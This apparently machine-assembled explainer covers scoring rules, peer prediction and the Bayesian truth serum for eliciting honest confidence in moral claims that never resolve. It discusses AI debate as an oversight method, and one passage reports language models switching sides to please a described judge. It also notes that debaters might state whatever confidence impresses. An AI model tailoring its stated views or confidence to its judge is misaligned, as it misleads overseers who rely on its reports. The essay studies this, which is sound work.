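# Peer prediction and the Bayesian truth serum for scoring moral claims that never resolve

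## Why can a moral claim not be scored like a forecast?

Peer prediction and the Bayesian truth serum are methods for rewarding honest reports on questions whose answers nobody can check. Both compare each person's report with other people's reports. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) reviews more than 25 such methods. Their possible uses range from drug trials, where only the patient knows which side effects occurred, to forecasts whose outcomes the people asking may not live to see.

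The standard tool for rewarding honest probabilities is the proper scoring rule, which scores people's forecasts against what turns out to be true. This works for a forecast of rain because people can later check whether it rained, but no later observation settles a moral dispute.

### Scoring a rain forecast

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worried that weather forecasters were "playing the system", because a badly chosen scoring scheme could give them a better score for forecasting something other than what they expected. Brier proposed asking for a probability and measuring its squared distance from what happened, counting an event as 1 if it occurs and 0 if it does not. If *p* is the stated chance of rain, the squared distances for "rain" and "no rain" add up to 2(1 − *p*)² on a wet day and 2*p*² on a dry one. A perfect score is 0 and the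 worst is 2.

The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so it is ln *p* on a wet day and ln(1 − *p*) on a dry one. Here a higher score is better, and the maximum is zero.

A credence is the probability a person or model assigns to a claim being true. A forecaster whose credence in rain tomorrow is 70% can work out in advance the average score she would expect from each probability she could state, weighting the score for rain by 0.7 and the score for no rain by 0.3.

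| Stated chance of rain | Brier, wet | Brier, dry | Brier, expected | Log, wet | Log, dry | Log, expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 70% | 0.18 | 0.98 | **0.42** | −0.36 | −1.20 | **−0.61** |
| 90% | 0.02 | 1.62 | 0.50 | −0.11 | −2.30 | −0.76 |
| 100% | 0 | 2 | 0.60 | 0 | −∞ | −∞ |

On both measures she does best by saying 70%. The table shows only four options, but for any stated probability *p* her expected Brier score is 0.42 + 2(*p* − 0.7)², which is lowest only when *p* equals her belief. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives the general definition. Let S(P, Q) be the reward a forecaster expects from stating P while believing Q. The rule is proper if S(Q, Q) is at least as large as S(P, Q) for every P, and strictly proper if the two are equal only when P = Q.

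Some sensible-looking scoring rules reward forecasters for exaggerating. Suppose an employer paid the forecaster the probability she had put on what happened. If she believed an event had a 70% chance and reported a probability of *p*, she would expect 0.7*p* + 0.3(1 − *p*), or 0.3 + 0.4*p*, which rises until *p* = 1. She would earn 0.58 on average by saying 70% and 0.70 by claiming to be certain. Gneiting and Raftery warn against this "linear score" for the same reason, despite its intuitive appeal.

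The forecaster calculates the expected scores herself, but her actual score comes from either the wet column or the dry column, and someone has to observe whether it rained to know which. Brier could score ten real forecasts (they came to 0.19) because all ten occasions had passed and it had rained on three of them. The event that settles a claim in this way is called its resolution.

### What could resolve a moral claim?

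A person can have a credence of 70% in the claim "it is wrong to buy factory-farmed meat", just as they can in a forecast of rain. Here, "moral confidence" means a credence of this kind. The formulas still need a 1 or a 0 for whether the claim is true, and it is hard to say where that value would come from.

Some questions in this dispute do resolve. Researchers can study how much chickens suffer in crowded sheds, or whether farmers raise fewer birds when one shopper doesn't buy the meat. But two people could agree on every such finding and still disagree about whether buying the meat is wrong. A law, an opinion poll or a vote among philosophers would give a clear result, but only about what legislators, the public or philosophers think. Someone might be 80% confident that buying the meat is wrong and only 10% confident that most people will ever agree.

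Some unanswered questions are much easier to score than others, such as those whose answers are merely late. In Lehmann's example, a manager who wants a forecast of next quarter's demand can wait for the quarter to end and then apply a proper scoring rule. Delay becomes a problem when it outlasts the people involved, or when the forecast event would eliminate the reward. For example, an employee who will be paid for a forecast after the quarter ends has an incentive to report zero risk of the firm's bankruptcy, because if the firm fails, the employee won't be paid anyway.

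Other answers exist but cost too much to obtain. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, mention the effects of policies and the moderation of online content, where platforms have no cheap way to establish who was right. Checking only a few answers, chosen at random, reduces the cost. Lehmann points out that honesty is still the best policy when a check is unlikely, because the chance of a check multiplies every expected score by the same positive number and leaves their order unchanged. A funder could ask for forecasts of whether ten scientific studies will replicate, then pay to repeat just one, chosen at random. In the rain example, saying 90% instead of 70% worsens the forecaster's Brier score by 0.08 points on average. With a one-in-ten chance of a check, the average loss falls to 0.008 points, so she still does better by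 saying 70%.

If there is no chance of a check, she earns the same score whatever she reports. The same is true of the claim about meat if no observation would settle it. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) argue in *Beyond Verdicts* that, outside extreme cases, moral "ground truth" is unattainable as a standard for evaluation because reasonable people can disagree about most moral problems of any complexity. They do not think pooling judgments solves this, since different ways of pooling give different results, there is no agreed way to choose among them, and the pooled view may contradict itself. Their argument is about what an evaluator can know, and the scoring problem is the same whether or not there is a moral truth beyond the evaluator's reach.

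### Why a debater's confidence would be worth having

The problem matters in practice for AI debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides of a question before a human or AI judge. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed it as a way for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. In this zero-sum game, two debaters each answer a question and take turns making short statements, and the judge picks a winner. The central hope is that lying is harder than refuting a lie, so that a system trained to win would learn to be honest. Whether that holds is an open empirical question, and Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, list it among the claims that a safety argument built on debate would have to establish. Results so far depend on who is judging. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate,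 but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), the accuracy of a weighted vote of several human judges rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, while no way of combining judges significantly improved the accuracy of weaker language models.

Accuracy figures like these can only be calculated for questions with known answers. Irving and colleagues conceded that someone could expect debate to work for telling cats from dogs in a hidden photograph and still doubt that it would work for complex moral questions, where the judge may start from a mistaken moral sentiment and refuse to change their mind.

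A judge who hears two AI systems argue about factory-farmed meat also learns little about what either of them believes. The organisers often assign the sides, as in the experiments of *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). Letting debaters choose does not solve this. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) asked four language models 300 moral and opinion questions and kept the 145 on which every model stuck to its answer when the question was reworded. They then described to each model a judge whose outlook clashed with its answer, and asked which side it would rather defend. The models often switched to the judge's side, but they rarely switched when no judge was described.

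The arguments are also an unreliable guide. Carro and colleagues found that models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed, but a second AI judge, comparing single arguments in pairs, rated those that went against a model's beliefs as clearer and more relevant. The researchers call their measure of belief relatively weak, so these results are suggestive at most.

A stated credence would fill some of this gap. A debater that argues the purchase is wrong and says it is 95% confident tells the judge something different from one that makes the same case at 55%, particularly if it has weighed more arguments than the judge could. Irving and colleagues similarly suggested that when an argument combines several weak pieces of evidence, debaters should state their confidence in each point, and an opponent could attack a weak point only if the debater had overstated that confidence.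 But a debater rewarded only for winning will give whatever number impresses the judge, so the number is useful only if the debater is also rewarded for reporting it honestly.

Current methods of grading AI moral answers were built for other purposes. Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers on the moral competence of language models and found that 52 compared the models' judgments with a reference standard, such as crowd workers' labels or expert opinion. *MoReBench* (Handoko, Siegel and Lee, 2026) uses a rubric of 23,018 criteria for 1,000 scenarios, which 53 experts in moral philosophy helped produce. An AI judge decides which criteria a model's reasoning meets. *Beyond Human Judgment* (Skorski and Landowska, 2025) used more than 250,000 labels from nearly 700 annotators and modelled the annotators' disagreements, where earlier work had taken a majority vote. The task was to detect moral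 values expressed in a text, such as fairness or loyalty, which a model could do perfectly without any view on what is right.

Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, count the lack of high-quality ground-truth data on moral norms among the field's main gaps. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) attributes to Haas and colleagues the worry that a model may imitate moral reasoning without having stable commitments. Better rubrics might help with both problems, but rubrics give credit for raising the right considerations and labels give credit for matching the annotators, so a model with 70% credence in a moral claim gains nothing from either by reporting 70%.

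### Sincerity, information and truth

A score for moral confidence might reward people for reporting what they believe (sincerity), for basing their reports on real evidence (information), or for having correct beliefs (truth).

When the question is whether it will rain, a proper scoring rule rewards sincerity, evidence-gathering and accuracy together. The forecaster reports her real credence because any other number would worsen her expected score. She also has a reason to look for evidence. Suppose she is at 70%, and a radar image would move her to 95% with probability two-thirds and to 20% otherwise. Looking at it improves her expected Brier score from 0.42 to 0.17 (lower is better). And because the score depends on the actual weather, a forecaster whose beliefs are badly wrong will do badly over time, however sincerely she holds them.

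Without an outcome to check against, as there is with a weather forecast, a judgment can be sincere without being informed or true. A judge who has never thought about farming may sincerely put 70% on a moral claim about it, but that answer is nearly worthless. Lehmann notes that even reporting one's own belief accurately takes some effort, and that a respondent paid a flat fee has no financial reason to make it. Carro and colleagues stress that lying requires believing the claim to be false, so a debater convinced of a wrong answer can defend it without lying, perhaps as effectively as an opponent who is right. So even if a method made AI debaters perfectly sincere, we still wouldn't know whether to trust their moral views.

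### A panel of judges

When there is no answer to check a person's report against, a scoring rule can base the reward on other people's reports instead. Such rewards depend on what we can infer from one person's view about everyone else's.

A panel of judges considers the claim that it is wrong to buy factory-farmed meat. Each judge thinks about it alone and either finds it compelling or does not. That private impression is the judge's signal, which the judge can use as evidence when making a report. The judges come from one of two kinds of population, and nobody knows which. In one kind, 90% of judges find the claim compelling, and in the other, 60% do. Every judge knows these figures and, before thinking about the claim, regards the two kinds as equally likely. Because the judges share these starting probabilities, called the common prior, they differ only in the signals they receive.

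Now suppose a judge finds the claim compelling. That is more likely in the 90% population, so she should shift towards it. By Bayes' rule, her probability of being in the 90% population is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.6.

The share of other judges she expects to assent is then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.78.

A judge who does not find the claim compelling makes the same calculation with the shares of dissenters, 10% and 40%:

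(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.05 / 0.25 = 0.2.

She expects 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.66 of the others to assent.

| Judge's own signal | Probability of the 90% population | Expected assent among others | Expected dissent among others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the claim compelling | 60% | 78% | 22% |
| Does not | 20% | 66% | 34% |

Both judges expect most of the others to assent, but the dissenter expects noticeably more dissent than the assenter does. A judge's signal therefore affects her predictions about other people, and an organiser can compare those predictions with what the others report.

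The common prior is a strong assumption. Lifelong vegetarians and cattle farmers probably start with very different ideas of what their neighbours think about meat. The example also can't show whether the claim about buying meat is true, because the judges use Bayes' rule only to update their beliefs about one another. In the model of Srinivasan and colleagues, by contrast, each signal is evidence about a real outcome, even if nobody ever observes it.

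Paying judges by comparing their reports turns the panel into a game, because each judge's best report depends on what she expects the others to report. A rain forecaster, by contrast, does best by reporting honestly whatever her colleagues say. An equilibrium is a pattern of reporting from which no judge gains by departing alone. In a truthful equilibrium, honest reporting is each judge's best choice provided the others report honestly. The same reward may also allow an uninformative equilibrium, in which everyone does best by giving the same report whatever their signal. For example, every judge might answer "compelling", including those who disagree, and the organiser would have paid for a unanimous verdict without learning which population the judges came from.

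## How does peer prediction reward honesty without an answer key?

The simplest way to pay the panel, called output agreement, is to pair the judges and give each a dollar if their answers match. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the ESP Game, in which two players label the same image. Paying for agreement makes sense there because a player who sees a dog has good reason to expect her partner to type "dog" too.

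Paying judges to agree with each other can reward lying when a judge holds a view that she knows most people reject. Suppose the organiser asks each judge to answer "wrong" if she finds the claim about factory-farmed meat compelling and "permissible" if she does not, and pays her a dollar if her answer matches a peer's. A dissenter who expects 66% of her peers to answer "wrong" expects to earn 66 cents by lying and 34 cents by telling the truth. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) describes the same problem in online reviews. A customer who has a bad experience with a highly rated eBay seller still expects the next customer to have a good one, so she will keep her complaint to herself if she is rewarded for agreeing with other customers.

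### Turning an answer into a forecast

Miller and colleagues made honesty pay by using the gap between the dissenter's forecast of assent (66%) and the assenter's (78%). They called their method peer prediction. On the panel, it would go like this:

1. The organiser works out from the common prior what each answer implies about the other judges. "Wrong" implies a 78% chance that another judge will say "wrong", and "permissible" implies a 66% chance.
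2. Each judge privately gives a one-word answer.
3. The organiser picks another judge for each of them, whose answer serves as the reference report.
4. The organiser treats each judge's answer as the forecast it implies, and applies a proper scoring rule to that forecast. The reference report takes the place of the weather.

With the logarithmic score, the judges can expect the following.

| Answer | Score if the peer says "wrong" | Score if the peer says "permissible" | Expected by an assenter | Expected by a dissenter |
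|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Wrong" | ln 0.78 = −0.25 | ln 0.22 = −1.51 | **−0.53** | −0.68 |
| "Permissible" | ln 0.66 = −0.42 | ln 0.34 = −1.08 | −0.56 | **−0.64** |

If the dissenter honestly answers "permissible", she expects a score of 0.66 × ln 0.66 + 0.34 × ln 0.34, or −0.64. If she lies, the organiser scores her on a forecast of 78%, which she thinks is too high, and she expects 0.66 × ln 0.78 + 0.34 × ln 0.22, or −0.68. Honesty gives her the better expected score even though she thinks her peer will probably say "wrong", because the organiser then scores her on a forecast of 66%, which is exactly what she believes. She doesn't have to do this arithmetic herself, as long as she trusts the organiser to do it correctly.

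Honesty is her best choice only if her peer is honest too, so this is a truthful equilibrium. It holds for any strictly proper scoring rule, and it still holds if the organiser multiplies all the scores by a positive number or adds a constant. Adding a constant is useful because logarithmic scores are never positive, and few people would join a panel if they could only lose money.

An organiser can reward effort by multiplying the scores, but on this panel the multiplier would have to be large. A judge who answers "wrong" without thinking expects a score of −0.565, while one who thinks about the claim and answers honestly expects −0.555 on average. Thinking raises her expected score by only 0.0094 points. If she values the effort at $5, the organiser must make each point worth more than $530, and her pay would then vary by about $670 depending on what her peer said. The incentive is small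 because the two kinds of judge make similar predictions about everyone else.

### What the organiser has to know

The organiser needs the common prior to calculate the 78% and the 66%. Witkowski and Parkes (2014) write in *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* that the respondents must share a prior and the mechanism must know it. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating it from past ratings, which is feasible for a website with thousands of reviewed products. An organiser with records of many earlier moral panels might do something similar.

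Records don't help if the judges start from different assumptions. With the scores above, a judge does better by saying "wrong" if she expects more than about 72% of her peers to say it, and by saying "permissible" otherwise. Suppose a judge grew up among cattle farmers and starts out 90% sure that she is in the population where only 60% find the claim compelling. She then finds it compelling, and by Bayes' rule she now expects 64% of the others to say "wrong". That is below 72%, so she expects a score of −0.65 if she lies and says "permissible", and −0.70 if she truthfully says "wrong".

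Miller and colleagues propose letting respondents report their starting beliefs separately, ideally before they try the product. This suits restaurant reviews better than moral questions, because most people already have a view on, say, eating meat before the organiser can ask for their starting beliefs. Witkowski and Parkes make the same point about opinion polls when discussing a related scheme that collects reports before and after people receive their signals.

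Judges may also know things about one another. Miller and colleagues discuss an employee who has her own opinion of a business plan and also a good idea of what her boss will think. If the organiser scores her against the boss, no scoring function can separate her own opinion from what she expects the boss to think, and she becomes at least partly a "yes-man". A judge who knew that her reference peer was a vegetarian would likewise have a reason to shift her answer towards what she expected a vegetarian to say.

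### Agreeing on one answer

If all the other judges say "wrong" regardless of what they think, the remaining judge does best by saying it too, since she scores −0.25 for "wrong" and −0.42 for "permissible". This equilibrium is uninformative, and it gives everyone a higher score than honesty, which averages −0.56. Always saying "permissible" is also an equilibrium, but everyone would score −1.08, so the panel would have little reason to stay there.

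Shnayder and colleagues cite a proof by Jurca and Faltings that this problem arises, whatever the numbers, when two people answer a single yes/no question and report nothing else. If honesty is an equilibrium, some uninformative equilibrium gives a higher reward. Shnayder and colleagues worry that such rewards could make people less honest, since respondents who would have told the truth without a reward now have a reason to coordinate their answers.

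Miller and colleagues' main defence against collusion is to balance the budget. With at least three judges, the organiser can charge each judge's score to another judge whose own report has no effect on it. The payments then always add up to zero, so the panel as a whole can't profit from agreeing on an answer. But if the rest of the panel says "wrong", each judge's best reply is still to say "wrong", which also takes less effort than thinking about the claim. In a modified version for large groups, the honest equilibrium pays strictly more than any other, but according to *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020), the organiser still needs to know the full prior.

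Judges could also swap the labels, with assenters saying "permissible" and dissenters saying "wrong". On this panel the swap would not be an equilibrium, because a dissenter would expect −1.08 for saying "wrong" and −0.85 for saying "permissible". But if the two answers were equally common and equally informative, the swap would be an equilibrium. The panel would earn the same score as an honest one, and the organiser would mistake every verdict for its opposite.

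### Comparing answers across many questions

Witkowski and Parkes cite another impossibility result by Jurca and Faltings, which shows that an organiser who does not know the prior and collects only answers cannot make honesty an equilibrium. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) describes two ways around this. The organiser can ask people to predict each other's answers, as in the Bayesian truth serum, or can ask them many similar questions and use the pattern of answers in place of the prior.

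Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) took the many-question route for yes/no answers. When two judges have considered the same claim, the organiser pays each of them 1 if their answers match. The organiser then takes one judge's answer to a different claim and the other judge's answer to a third claim, and deducts 1 if those match. The judges don't know in advance which claims will count towards the payment and which towards the deduction. The expected payment is

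P(answers match on the same claim) − P(answers match on different claims).

Suppose the panel judges a long list of moral claims, and each claim, independently of the others, is equally likely to draw 90% or 60% assent. Honest judges then say "wrong" 75% of the time across the list.

| Judge's signal | Answer | Chance of matching a peer on this claim | Chance of matching a peer on another claim | Difference |
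|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the claim compelling | "Wrong" | 78% | 75% | **+0.03** |
| Finds the claim compelling | "Permissible" | 22% | 25% | −0.03 |
| Does not | "Wrong" | 66% | 75% | −0.09 |
| Does not | "Permissible" | 34% | 25% | **+0.09** |

The dissenter is still less likely to match her peer by saying "permissible" than by saying "wrong". But "wrong" is a popular answer to every claim on the list, so the deduction cancels the advantage of giving it. Two honest judges agree on 67% of shared claims and 62.5% of unrelated ones, so they earn 0.67 − 0.625 = 0.045 on average. Two judges who always say "wrong" earn 1 − 1 = 0. The organiser can run the scheme without knowing these figures, but must assume that the judges' signals are positively correlated.

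If everyone swaps the labels, they earn the same 0.045, because the swap changes none of the matches. Shnayder and colleagues doubt that this matters in practice, since people would have to coordinate on the swap and would gain nothing by it. A worried organiser could add a claim such as "it is wrong to torture animals for fun" and check which label the panel gives it.

### More than two answers

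Reports of moral confidence need more than two possible answers. Suppose the organiser offers five levels, from 10% to 90%. When one judge is 90% confident, a peer is probably more likely than average to be 70% confident, and also more likely to be 90% confident. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, judges could then score higher by merging neighbouring levels, for instance by all reporting 90% whenever they are 70% or 90% confident.

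Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule makes honesty the highest-scoring strategy only if, when one grader arrives at a grade, a peer becomes less likely than usual to arrive at each of the other grades. Shnayder and colleagues checked for this pattern in 325,523 grades that students on 17 online courses had given each other. It held for only about a third of the questions with three possible grades, and for none with four or five.

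Their alternative is correlated agreement. For each pair of answers *i* and *j*, the organiser calculates

Δ(*i*, *j*) = P(*i* and *j* on the same question) − P(*i*) P(*j*)

and counts the pair as a match whenever Δ is positive. A judge who says 70% then matches a peer who says 90%, and neither has a reason to shade her answer towards the other's. The organiser has to know which pairs are positively correlated, or estimate this from answers to a large number of questions.

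The guarantee is also weaker. No strategy earns more than honesty, and answering without looking at the question earns nothing, but some lies can earn as much as the truth. If "monkey" and "ape" are positively correlated with exactly the same answers from a peer, someone who sees an ape loses nothing by reporting a monkey. Likewise, if peers respond in much the same way to claims a judge puts at 70% and claims she puts at 90%, she has no reason to report the difference.

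### Paying by determinant

Kong (2019), in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*, found a payment that requires neither the prior nor the signs of the correlations. It comes from a measure of how closely two people's answers are related, which Kong calls determinant-based mutual information. The organiser divides the questions into two groups and counts the pairs of answers in each. For yes/no questions, let *a* be the number of claims that both judges call "wrong", *d* the number that both call "permissible", and *b* and *c* the numbers on which they disagree in each direction. The payment is

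(*a*₁*d*₁ − *b*₁*c*₁) × (*a*₂*d*₂ − *b*₂*c*₂).

Suppose Ann and Bea judge ten claims, five in each group.

| | Both "wrong" (*a*) | Only Ann "wrong" (*b*) | Only Bea "wrong" (*c*) | Both "permissible" (*d*) | *ad* − *bc* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Second group | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Each receives 3 × 4 = 12. If Ann had called everything "wrong", *c* and *d* would have been zero in both groups and she would have earned nothing. If she had swapped her labels throughout, both determinants would have changed sign and she would still have earned −3 × −4 = 12. In Kong's example, two people mostly disagree, which gives determinants of −6 and −4 and a payment of 24. A vegetarian and a cattle farmer who reliably contradict each other can therefore both earn money by being honest.

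The expected payment is proportional to the square of the determinant of the table that gives the probability of each pair of answers from Ann and Bea. If Ann reverses one answer in ten at random, she multiplies this determinant by 0.8 and her expected payment by 0.64. Reversing every answer leaves her expected payment unchanged, and any other departure from honesty multiplies it by less than 1. These factors don't depend on the rule Bea follows, so Ann does at least as well by being honest even if Bea lies. Kong calls such a scheme dominantly truthful, and four yes/no questions are enough for it.

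The reward for honesty can still be tiny. The panel's determinant is 0.0225, so two honest judges would score about 0.2 on average on ten claims and 0.002 on four. Ann and Bea were lucky to score 12, which is far above either average.

A guarantee of this kind is harder to achieve when judges report on a finer scale. Kong (2026) proves in *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* that with *n* possible answers, 2*n* questions are the fewest that can support one, so five levels of confidence would take ten claims. With three or more possible answers, the determinant can also be zero even when the judges' answers are related. That would happen on the panel because its claims come in only two kinds, so honest judges choosing among three or more levels would earn zero on average. If one judge answers on a five-point scale and her peer answers yes or no, no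 scheme that meets Kong's conditions with a finite number of questions can give the judge using the five-point scale an expected payment above zero.

Kong's 2019 proof also assumes that each person applies the same reporting rule to every question. Frongillo (2026), in *Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism*, considers people who see all the questions before answering, as a reviewer with a stack of papers might. Honesty is still an equilibrium, but it no longer earns the most. In Frongillo's example, two people answer four questions, and on each they receive the same signal, which is equally likely to be yes or no. They earn 1/4 on average if they answer honestly, but 1 if they both write yes, no, yes, no without reading anything. Kong's protocol gives each person the questions in a separate random order, which makes this kind of coordination harder.

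Frongillo also mentions that honesty generally stops being an equilibrium when people have to round continuously varying impressions to a few answers. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) finds that both Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme and Kong's can have equilibria only at particular thresholds. So judges who are asked to say "wrong" whenever their credence is above 50% may earn more by using some other cut-off.

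### Are moral claims alike enough?

All these many-question schemes require the tasks to be what Kong calls "a priori similar". Before receiving their signals, respondents must expect the same pattern of answers to every question, and the answers to one question must reveal nothing about the answers to another. Under this assumption, respondents don't need a common prior. Vegetarians and farmers can disagree about how popular the claims will be, as long as each regards the claims as interchangeable.

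Kong's examples are similar questions, such as whether you like Panda Express and whether you like Chick-fil-A. Moral claims are less alike, and people often know how others view a claim before they have thought about it themselves. In the example above, the dissenter gained 0.09 by honestly answering "permissible" because the average claim on the list drew 75% assent. If the same claim about meat were on a list where the average was 50%, "permissible" would score her 0.34 − 0.50 = −0.16 and "wrong" would score her +0.16, so she would do better by lying, as under output agreement. Both kinds of judge do better by answering honestly only if the average assent to the other claims is between 66% and 78%.

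Kong's payment has the same weakness. Suppose 95% of judges find each claim in one half of the set compelling, only 5% find each claim in the other half compelling, and everyone knows which half is which. Two judges who report each claim's reputation would earn about 50% more on average than two who answer honestly. Shnayder and colleagues give a similar warning about students who grade essays by their length.

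The organiser could sort claims into batches that should draw similar levels of assent, but that requires some of the prior knowledge these schemes were supposed to make unnecessary. The organiser could instead write variations on a single case, such as buying meat, eggs or leather from farms with different conditions. Those claims would be similar but probably not independent, because people often judge such cases by a common principle. If the panel's general concern for animals set assent at 90% for every claim or at 60% for every claim, honest judges would agree 67% of the time both on the same claim and across different claims, so Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme would give them an average score of zero.

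## How does the Bayesian truth serum protect minority opinions?

A peer prediction scheme can score answers to a single claim only if its organiser knows the common prior. Drazen Prelec of MIT found in *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004) that the organiser does not need to know the prior if respondents give their own answer and also predict how everyone's answers will divide. For example, one judge on the panel might say "permissible" and predict that 66% of judges will say "wrong".

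The Bayesian truth serum rewards answers that are more common than respondents collectively predicted, and it also rewards accurate predictions. An answer that 10% of people give scores well if they predicted 5% on average, and badly if they predicted 25%. A judge with an unpopular view can therefore score higher than the majority if her view is more common than people predicted.

### Why people should expect to be underestimated

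Each judge's own opinion is a sample of one from the panel, which is why the dissenter expects 34% of the others to dissent and an assenter expects only 22%. The dissenter knows the other judges will make these same two predictions, so she should expect the average prediction to be about 26%. Her view will therefore probably be more common than people predicted, even though she is fairly sure it is a minority view. Prelec gives the example of a man who has had more than 20 sexual partners in the past year. He may think only 5% of people could say the same, but he should expect the average estimate to be lower, perhaps 2%.

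Assenters reason the same way, expecting 78% assent and an average prediction of about 75%. Each side expects the average prediction to underestimate how common its own answer is, but in any one population only one side can be right.

### The score

Suppose a question has *m* possible answers and a judge gives answer *k*. Her score is

ln(*f*ₖ / *g*ₖ) + α × [*f*₁ ln(*y*₁ / *f*₁) + … + *f*ₘ ln(*y*ₘ / *f*ₘ)].

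- *f*ₖ is the share of respondents who gave answer *k*.
- *g*ₖ is the average share that they predicted for it. The average is a geometric mean, so the organiser averages the logarithms of the predictions and converts the result back.
- *y*₁ to *y*ₘ are the shares that this judge predicted for each answer.
- α is a positive number, chosen by the organiser, that sets how much the predictions count.

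The term before α is the information score. It is positive when an answer is more common than predicted and negative when the answer is less common. The expression in square brackets is the prediction score, which is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other. The prediction score works like the logarithmic score, so a judge does best by predicting the shares she expects. In a very large group, her answer affects only her information score, and her prediction affects only her prediction score.

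On a large panel of honest judges, the information scores depend on which population the judges came from.

| Population | Answer | Actual share | Average predicted share | Information score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% assent | "Wrong" | 90% | 77% | +0.16 |
| 90% assent | "Permissible" | 10% | 23% | −0.83 |
| 60% assent | "Wrong" | 60% | 73% | −0.20 |
| 60% assent | "Permissible" | 40% | 26% | +0.42 |

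In the second population most judges still say "wrong", but "permissible" is the answer that earns points. No judge knows which population she is in. The dissenter gives a 20% probability to being in the first and 80% to being in the second, so she expects 0.2 × (−0.83) + 0.8 × 0.42 = 0.17 for an honest answer. The assenter gives the first a 60% probability.

| Judge's signal | Expected score for "wrong" | Expected score for "permissible" |
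|---|---|---|
| Finds the claim compelling | **+0.02** | −0.33 |
| Does not | −0.12 | **+0.17** |

Under output agreement, the dissenter could nearly double her expected score by lying. Under the Bayesian truth serum, lying lowers her expected score by 0.30 points. She will still lose 0.83 points by being honest if 90% of the panel assents, but she thinks that is unlikely.

In *Bayesian Truth Serum and Information Theory*, Cvitanic, Prelec and colleagues describe the same score with α = 1 as a series of duels. Each judge receives points from everyone who predicted too small a share for her answer, and gives points to everyone whose answer she underestimated. In the 60% population, a dissenter receives ln(0.40 / 0.22) = 0.60 points from each assenter and ln(0.40 / 0.34) = 0.16 from each fellow dissenter. The average over the panel is her information score, 0.42. The points she loses to the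 others make up her prediction score.

### Three theorems

Prelec proved three results about very large groups whose members share a common prior and whose different signals lead to different beliefs about the group:

1. Honest answers and honest predictions form an equilibrium for any positive α.
2. No other equilibrium gives respondents a higher expected information score.
3. If α = 1, an honest respondent's total score is the logarithm of the probability she gave to the actual distribution of opinion, plus a constant that is the same for everyone.

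The proof of the first theorem depends on a consequence of Bayes' rule. Suppose the dissenter and one assenter are in the 60% population. The assenter predicted 22% dissent, and the actual figure is 40%, 1.82 times as high. If she saw the dissenter's honest answer, her probability of being in the 60% population would rise from 40% to 73%, also a factor of 1.82. Bayes' rule makes these two factors equal for every answer, every peer and every population.

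The information score averages the logarithms of these factors over all the peers. A judge therefore gets the same score as if the organiser passed her answer to each peer and rewarded her for how much it improved the peer's forecast of the population, measured by the logarithmic score. The dissenter's honest answer would move the assenter to 73% on the 60% population, which is the forecast the dissenter would make herself if she knew both their signals. Answering "wrong" would move the assenter to 31%. Because the logarithmic score is proper, the dissenter expects to score highest when the assenter's forecast matches the one she would make with both signals.

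The second theorem concerns collusion. If all the judges say "wrong" and predict that all will, the actual and predicted shares are both 100%, and everyone's information score is ln 1 = 0, whereas honest judges average 0.056. If each dissenter tossed a coin and said "wrong" on heads, and everyone allowed for this in their predictions, the average would fall to 0.024. In general, judges who blur their answers score lower because they reveal less about the population. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) uses this fact to give a simpler proof than Prelec's. But a panel that swapped the labels would reveal as much as an honest one and earn the same score.

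This protection covers only the information score. When α = 1, some judges' gains equal other judges' losses, so the panel averages zero whether its members are honest or unanimous. The organiser can make honesty score higher than unanimity by giving predictions less weight. With α = 0.1, honest judges would average 0.051 in total and unanimous ones would still average zero. But Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) prove in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* that in a finite group, if the organiser includes each respondent's own reports in the averages, α = 1 is the only weight at which her exact honest prediction is her best one. With other weights she gains by misreporting it slightly, though less and less as the group grows.

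The panel's total scores illustrate the third theorem.

| Population | Judge | Probability she gave to this population | Total score (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% assent | Assenter | 60% | +0.11 |
| 90% assent | Dissenter | 20% | −0.99 |
| 60% assent | Assenter | 40% | −0.28 |
| 60% assent | Dissenter | 80% | +0.42 |

The assenter leads by ln(0.60 / 0.20) = 1.10 points in the 90% population, and the dissenter leads by ln(0.80 / 0.40) = 0.69 points in the 60% population. The scores rank the judges by how well they understood the panel, so the judge with the highest score could still be mistaken about the meat.

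### Scoring a stated probability

So far the judges have answered in one word, but Prelec claims that the method can also elicit honest credences in any clear proposition, even one whose truth nobody can ever establish. His example is that this is our final century. He calculated the expected information score of each possible report for someone who is 90% sure of this, under two different priors about what other people believe. Reporting 90% scored best under both priors.

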